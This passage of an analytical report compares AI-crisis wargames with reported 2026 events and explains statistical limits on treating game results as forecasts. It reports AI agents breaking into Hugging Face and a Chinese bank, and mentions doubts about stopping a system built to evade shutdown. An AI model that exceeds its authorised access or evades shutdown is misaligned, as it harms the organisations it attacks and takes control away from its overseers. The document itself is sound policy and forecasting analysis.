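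**Suspicion of China.** The November outages come closest to testing whether the government would suspect China, because they hit aviation, business and a spy agency within a short time and had no obvious cause. The government ruled out a foreign attack in about a week, and Trump met Xi warmly the day after the intelligence official's statement. But nobody outside the government knows what officials suspected before then, or whether they discussed a response. The outages also had innocent explanations, such as failed software updates. A government that stayed calm about them might still blame China for an attack like the one on Los Angeles, which killed 26 people and had no innocent explanation.

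The players in Robot Insurgency wanted a channel with China that both sides would already know how to use when a crisis came. The real governments began work on one before the July attack, in response to a new model's capabilities rather than an accident. That is slightly more encouraging than what Intelligence Rising's facilitators expected, which was that complacent governments might need a "warning shot" before they returned to the issue.

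The real talks also show how Beijing responds, which RAND's games about an American cabinet couldn't. China's representatives dismissed the subject in 2024 but accepted a channel in 2026. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi used the Shenzhen meeting to call for closer coordination against AI's safety risks and for keeping AI under human control. But a channel requires Beijing to give up very little. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the limited results of the September summit may already be close to the most the relationship allows, because China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up.

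In November Washington did a mild version of what players in Robot Insurgency thought it could not do, which was to confront Beijing and ask for its help at the same time. On 16 November the Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips, and China's foreign and commerce ministries objected. Three days later the two presidents discussed AI safety. Bessent's Treasury Department had helped write the chip rule, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*, and Bessent had also negotiated the dialogue. Restricting chips is much less confrontational than sending warships to the Taiwan Strait, so the players could still be right about a crisis, but their either-or choice seems too stark for ordinary rivalry.

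**Shutdown measures.** OpenAI's pauses were its own decisions, and the incidents gave governments little reason to close data centres or disconnect networks. Some politicians in both American parties, and parts of the industry, now support requiring a kill switch on advanced AI. Axios reported in *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) that researchers do not yet know whether people could stop a system designed to evade them. RAND's players also asked for shutdown tools and were just as unsure what would work.

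**Voluntary or binding rules.** In Intelligence Rising, governments regulated late while companies praised safety and kept racing. Events in 2026 looked similar. OpenAI backed mandatory federal safety rules in September, according to *AI doomsday fears mount as researchers warn of existential risks*. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, pointed out that the company had tried to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory audits in states including Massachusetts.

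This match is weak evidence that the games can predict government behavior, because Intelligence Rising's rules restrained governments from the start. Trump had also said repeatedly that regulation would help China, and anyone following the news could have predicted a voluntary accord from that alone. The accord may not be the final response. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, and Common Dreams reported that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, had already introduced a bill to ban AI that surpasses human cognition.

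### Mild incidents and easy matches

The 2026 incidents were far less severe than those in the games. Robot Insurgency opens with 26 deaths, and players in the loss-of-control games that RAND summarised in October have to imagine social legitimacy, economic stability and technical control all collapsing. Nobody is known to have died because of OpenAI's agents, and the company admitted responsibility before any government had to guess who was responsible. Players made many of their most alarming choices when people were dying and the attacker was unknown. The events of 2026 therefore don't show whether governments would behave as the players did in that situation.

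None of the organisers had written down, before July, a forecast of what governments would do and what would count as being wrong. RAND's Girven describes the exercises as practice for preparedness, so this isn't a failure, but it lets anyone comparing the games with events choose the comparisons afterwards. Suppose players in these games often did 20 different things, and each has a one-in-four chance of resembling some real event by luck. A search through all 20 will find about five matches even if the games contain no information about governments.

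Small changes of wording can also change a verdict. "Players wanted a channel to Beijing" counts as a match, but "players wanted China's help in shutting down AI agents" is untested. The voluntary accord matches the late and reactive governments of Intelligence Rising but not the Canadian workshop, whose report recommended treaties. SIGMA came to be remembered in this way for its Marine landing rather than its war with China, which never happened.

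The games may also have helped to produce the match on the channel. Serving and former officials took part in RAND's games, and RAND publishes the results to influence policy. If a player later argued at work for a channel to Beijing, the game helped to cause the event that now seems to confirm it. There is no public evidence that this happened, and the idea of a "red phone" for AI is older than the games. Still, a match would be stronger evidence if it concerned a government that had no contact with the organisers, such as China's.

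The mismatches are more useful to game designers. The Atlantic Council's Kitsch Liao told VOA that concrete scenarios in which AI errors start or prolong a war were still lacking. A scenario based on July 2026 could begin with a company phoning the White House to admit that its agents are inside a Chinese bank. The players would know who was responsible from the start, and would have to decide whether to tell Beijing, how much to tell it, and what to do if Beijing thought the warning was a cover story. Organisers could write down their predictions first and compare them with what the governments do when the channel gets its first real alert.

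### The companies' own exercises

AI companies have begun to hold exercises too. In October 2026 Axios reported that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies were privately gaming out the public and political revolt that would follow a catastrophe (reprinted by Ya Libnan as *AI companies plot "the day after"*, 2026). The executives thought the most likely catastrophe was a cyberattack that would shut down financial services, the internet, or even power and water. Many people in the industry told Axios they expected a major event within six to 12 months.

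That expectation is a forecast by people who know the technology well, not a result of the exercises. Some security specialists doubt it. Greg Notch, chief technology officer of the security company Expel, called Anthropic's warning about a swarm of agents taking over the internet "far-fetched", according to Entrepreneur's *AI Leaders Are Privately Gaming Out What Happens*.

OpenAI confirmed that its teams work through a range of scenarios and said it does not treat them as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment. The companies do not appear to have disclosed how many exercises they have held, who took part, whether anyone played a government or a rival company, how the scenarios unfolded, or what the players decided. Without these details, outsiders can't tell whether these were wargames, tabletop discussions or ordinary planning meetings.

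Axios describes planning focused on educating members of Congress. The companies know that regulation has no chance of passing now, and they want to shape the laws politicians would turn to after a disaster. An exercise with that purpose may reveal more about lobbying than about crisis management.

The companies' exercises could still fill the largest gap in the government games, which is how information about an incident gets from a company to the government. In RAND's two-turn format, an expert briefs the players, but the game doesn't show how the information reached the White House. In July, nobody else could be sure who had attacked Hugging Face until OpenAI recognised its own agents' work. A record of when company players decided to call the authorities, and what they held back, would help governments estimate how much warning they are likely to get.

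## How much weight a game result deserves as a forecast

Suppose OpenAI published the record of an exercise in which its players waited two days before telling the White House that their AI agents had broken into a bank. An official planning for such an incident would have to decide how much the record should change her estimate of how long the company would wait. Some people who run games would tell her to keep her estimate, and others would tell her to replace it with two days.

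### Exploring, informing and predicting

Robert Rubel, then chair of the wargaming department at the US Naval War College, argues in *The Epistemology of War Gaming* (2006) that a wargame "can never be truly predictive", because thousands of small accidents that no decision-maker controls affect a war. He calls the knowledge that games produce "indicative", because it can point to possibilities and to what might cause them. China Focus' *Wargaming Taiwan* similarly says that designers of games about an invasion of the island are trying to see how changes in behaviour affect the result at the margin, not to find even the probability of victory.

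In *Professional wargaming*, Curry (2020) examined declassified games, from British War Office rules of 1896 to recent games about Ukraine, and found significant errors. This record is a reason to be modest about forecasts from games. But errors alone can't show that games forecast worse than other methods, since experts who never play wargames also make errors.

RAND's researchers are cautious too. Smith and colleagues plan to look for trends only across "a sufficiently large number of runs" of one scenario, but they don't say how many that is. Girven says RAND's exercises are not for prediction, but also calls them "a growing empirical base" for understanding how people reason about AGI policy. At the time, RAND had run each scenario about six times on average. If three of six groups make the same choice, the true rate among such groups could plausibly be from 12% to 88%.

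The AI Futures Project used more than a dozen games to inform its AI 2027 forecast, and has now run over 30. The scenario's summary, as Manuel reposted it on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists wargames alongside trend extrapolations, expert feedback, experience at OpenAI and earlier forecasting successes. For 2025 and 2026, the forecast relied heavily on extending trends in computing power and test results. The games begin in April 2027, the last point at which the scenario feels to the project "anywhere close to a robust prediction". They therefore cover a period for which the project has little other evidence, so even a weak source may be worth using.

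The project does not appear to have published how any one run changed the forecast. The evidence is also somewhat circular, because each run starts from a situation in the scenario, which earlier runs helped shape. For example, the project reports that its games always include cyberattacks, but the games start just after China has stolen an American company's AI.

Armstrong (2001) gives role-play results the most weight as forecasts. He writes in *Role Playing* that if a management offer leads to a strike in four role-plays out of five, "one would predict an 80 percent chance of a strike". He bases this confidence on tests in which role-plays matched real decisions more often than experts' opinions did.

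Armstrong also made one public forecast before the event. In 1982, six of ten role-plays of the American football players' dispute ended in a strike, while an insurer was selling policies based on a much lower probability of one. On 8 July, The Philadelphia Inquirer printed his prediction that the players would strike, and they later did. One success is weak evidence of accuracy, but Armstrong risked being publicly wrong, which someone who finds a match after the event does not.

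Armstrong's rule assumes that an outcome is as likely in reality as it is in role-plays. Five sessions are also very few. If half of all such role-plays ended in a strike, five sessions would still produce at least four strikes about 19% of the time. Armstrong recommends about ten sessions, half of them with a different description of the dispute.

### How far one refusal should move an estimate

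Rubel accepts that knowledge is predictive to the extent that it helps someone choose between actions, so the disagreement is partly about degree. A likelihood ratio can express that degree by measuring how much more probable a result is if a claim is true than if it is false.

As an illustration, suppose an analyst thinks there is a 20% chance that Washington and Beijing would agree to pause AI development. She also thinks players refuse the agreement in 80% of games if the real states would refuse, and in 60% of games if the real states would agree. The likelihood ratio of a refusal is then 80/60, or about 1.33.

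We can represent her beliefs as 100 equally likely worlds, with one game in each. The states would agree in 20 of them, and the players refuse in 12 of those 20. In the other 80 worlds, the players refuse in 64. That makes 76 worlds with a refusal, and the states would agree in 12 of them. If she sees a refusal, her estimate of the chance that the states would agree falls from 20% to about 16%.

An agreement in the game would change her estimate much more. Players agree in eight of the 20 worlds where the states would agree and in 16 of the other 80, so her estimate would rise to eight in 24, or 33%. An agreement is more informative than a refusal because players in this game often refuse whatever the states would do.

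A percentage of games can mislead when used alone as a forecast. If players refused in seven of ten independent games, Armstrong's rule would put the chance of a real agreement at 30%. With the same numbers as before, the analyst's estimate would rise only from 20% to 21%, because seven refusals are about as likely if the states would really agree as if they would refuse.

Nobody has measured these two rates for an AI game, but an analyst can write down her guesses to show where she disagrees with other people. Someone who thinks the game is worthless as a forecast believes the two rates are equal. Someone who thinks players match the real decision four times in five, whatever that decision is, should lower the 20% to about 6% after one refusal.

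### Forty-three games and three facilitators

Repeating a game adds less information if the runs resemble one another. The effective sample size is the number of independent runs that would carry as much information as the actual runs. Three facilitators ran the 43 games of Intelligence Rising that Gruetzemacher and colleagues studied. They ran 20, 19 and 15 games, including some they shared. If games with the same facilitator tend to resemble one another, the effective sample size is smaller than 43.

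Let *n* be the number of games, *m* the number per facilitator and *r* the correlation between two games with the same facilitator. A correlation of 0 means that such games are no more alike than games with different facilitators, and 1 means that they always end the same way. The effective sample size is then

*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*r*).

The 43 games average about 14.3 per facilitator. Assuming a correlation of 0.3 between the results of games run by the same facilitator, they carry as much information as about nine independent games (43/5). This estimate depends heavily on the assumed correlation.

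| Correlation between one facilitator's games | Independent games that 43 games are worth |
|---|---|
| 0 | 43 |
| 0.1 | 18 |
| 0.3 | 9 |
| 0.5 | 6 |
| 1 | 3 |

If players refused an agreement in 70% of the games, the margin of error would be about 14 percentage points with 43 independent games and about 30 points with nine.

Extra games with the same three facilitators would add little evidence. At a correlation of 0.3, even 1,000 games would count as about ten independent ones. Dividing the original 43 among ten facilitators would make them count as about 22, so organisers should recruit more facilitators before they schedule more games. The formula also overstates the evidence from Intelligence Rising, because it treats the three facilitators as independent, although they compared notes for years.

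Players can create the same problem. Rubel describes a military organisation that combined the results of many wargames and gave more weight to findings that recurred more often. The same senior experts attended one game after another and repeated their views, which gave those views "artificial weight".

Similar events in different games may not be comparable. Rubel imagines two games in which several warships of one type are sunk. In one, the sinkings follow from an assessment of the ships' defences, while in the other the umpires sink them to see how commanders handle reports of losses. Counting thefts of AI models across several games could likewise combine events that happened for different reasons. Players choose to steal models in Intelligence Rising, but one theft is part of the starting situation in the AI Futures Project's exercise.

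Rubel advises attaching no significance to how often something happens across games. That is too strict for games designed as repetitions of one another, and he acknowledges that simple games run many times can produce valid statistics.

More runs also can't reveal a bias that all the runs share. The analyst with the 20% estimate might think there is an even chance that the scoring adds 20 percentage points to the refusal rate. If players refused in exactly 80% of an endless series of games, either the states would refuse and the scoring is neutral, or the states would agree and the scoring raised the rate from 60%. Her estimate of the chance of agreement would still be 20%. If she had known that the scoring was neutral, the same results would have practically ruled out an agreement.

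### Claims that games can support

The table ranks four uses by how much weight a typical AI exercise can bear.

| Use | What it requires | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Showing that something is possible | One run that reaches it by believable steps | High |
| Finding which belief drives a choice | Players' reasons, recorded as they decide | Moderate, as a hypothesis to test |
| Comparing two conditions | Random assignment and dozens of runs | Low in most AI exercises, high in a good experiment |
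| Estimating a probability | An unbiased design or a record of past accuracy | Very low so far |

Some lessons from games don't depend on the game being an accurate forecast. In one homeland security game, a state's emergency agency learned that it had to formally request federal help after a disaster and couldn't expect it to arrive automatically. The game prompted someone to check this, but the agency could have confirmed it by reading the rules.

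A possibility can also justify action without a good estimate of its probability. Before the Battle of Midway in 1942, the Japanese navy rehearsed its plan in a wargame. Somebody asked what would happen if American carriers ambushed the Japanese carriers during the attack on the island. According to Rubel, the planners didn't order more extensive searches in the sector where an ambush might come from, and the American carriers attacked from there. Extra searches would have been worthwhile even if the planners had put the chance of an ambush at 10%. A secure telephone line for a rogue AI crisis is a similarly modest precaution.

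Analysts have to separate the players' reasoning from the facilitator's rulings to find which belief drives a choice. Rubel proposes treating a game as artificial military history and tracing each event back to the decisions and rulings that produced it. In a game about an AI race, an analyst would learn more from an attack that followed from a team's fear of coming second than from one that began with a provocation the facilitator invented. The players' explanation is still only a hypothesis, because people can give reasons for choices they would have made anyway.

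A bias that makes a game's rates useless as forecasts can still leave the difference between them accurate. Suppose inspections would lower the real rate of refusal from 60% to 40%, and a game's design adds 20 points to both. Players would refuse in 80% of games without inspections and 60% of games with them. Both rates are too high, but the 20-point difference is correct. The difference can also be wrong, for example if the scoring makes players ignore inspections in the last round.

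Some evidence suggests that groups in a role-play can choose an outcome about as often as groups making real decisions. Armstrong describes a study by Norbert Kerr and colleagues that compared mock juries with juries who believed their verdicts would count in a university misconduct case. About half of the mock jurors privately thought the defendant guilty before they deliberated, but no mock jury convicted, and only one in 12 of the "real" juries did. The mock juries' verdicts were much closer to those of the "real" juries than a poll of the mock jurors would have been. But both kinds of jury judged the same case in similar roles, whereas researchers who run AI games can't put a sample of real cabinets through the same crisis.

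### What would make games usable as forecasts

Organisers who wanted to forecast would first have to turn a game's result into questions that can be checked against events. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, did this with scenarios about the United States, China and AI. According to Axios' *How crowd forecasting can predict the future* (2020), CSET broke the scenarios down into measures that the 1,000 members of its Foretell project could forecast, such as the level of US-China trade and the size of Defense Department grants for AI. If a pause collapsed in several games after one side refused inspectors, the question would be whether inspectors get access by a given date.

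Organisers would publish each question before play, along with the likelihood they assign to each possible result. An organiser who expects players to refuse in 80% of games if the real states would refuse, and in 60% otherwise, could not later present a single refusal as strong evidence.

They would also need facilitators who had not designed the game or trained together. Armstrong suggests that researchers write separate descriptions of the same situation, which would help expose bias in any one of them. Rubel wants disinterested sponsors, or at least disinterested analysts who can't lose their jobs over an unwelcome result.

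Players should come from the states they portray, at least in some of the runs. Armstrong thinks casting matters less than this implies, and he cites a 1977 review in which experts and novices produced similar results in political role-plays. But a novice and an expert from the same country may share a mistaken picture of Beijing. Organisers could also vary the instructions, as Armstrong recommends, asking some players to decide as they themselves would in the role and others as they think the actual leader would. If the two sets of results differed, readers should trust both less.

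Centres also need to publish results that show no effect. If a centre tested 20 conditions that made no difference to players, about one would appear statistically significant at the usual 5% threshold by chance. A reader who saw only that one would think the centre had found a real effect.

Finally, the forecasts need to be scored. A common measure, the Brier score, squares the gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. Suppose the games put the chance of a refusal at 80% and a panel of experts puts it at 70%. The games score 0.04 and the panel 0.09 if the state refuses, compared with 0.64 and 0.49 if it agrees.

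One event can't show whether games or panels forecast better. If games picked the right outcome 70% of the time and a panel 60%, and their errors were unrelated, researchers would need roughly 350 questions to have a good chance of detecting the difference. No single organiser is likely to produce that many, so organisers would have to share questions and results.

No AI exercise appears to have met all these conditions. The experiment on an AI weapon in the Taiwan Strait used random assignment, and its null result was published, but there was no real decision to compare it with. The AI Futures Project has published dated predictions and offers bets to people who disagree, but its scenario draws on so many sources besides games that nobody could tell whether a correct prediction came from the games.

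No study appears to have compared AI games with a forecasting panel, either. The closest evidence comes from other fields. Green found that experts who first wrote down similar past conflicts were right 45% of the time, more often than experts who used no formal method but less often than role-play.

Forecasters might do better with training and teamwork. *Forecasting Tournaments* describes a large geopolitical contest whose winner, the Good Judgment Project, beat the simple average of the crowd. The project trained its forecasters, put the best into elite teams and adjusted how it combined their estimates. Role-play has not been tested against a panel like that.

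Role-play has been compared with opinion polls in a setting with many parties. From 1908, students at Washington and Lee University held mock conventions to choose the presidential candidate of the party out of office. On the 12 occasions up to 1984 when polls were also available, the convention and the polls each picked the actual nominee eight times. Armstrong concludes that role-play works best when two parties interact. If so, a game about talks between Washington and Beijing would deserve more weight as a forecast than one that adds several companies, Europe and an AI.

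Organisers could test whether games improve forecasts by randomly assigning trained forecasters to two panels. Both would estimate probabilities for the same questions, such as whether Washington or Beijing will publicly confirm, by a set date, that it has used their channel for AI incidents. One panel would see no games, and the other would first read transcripts of games on each question. If the second panel's forecasts were more accurate over many such questions, the difference in accuracy would measure how much the games had helped.
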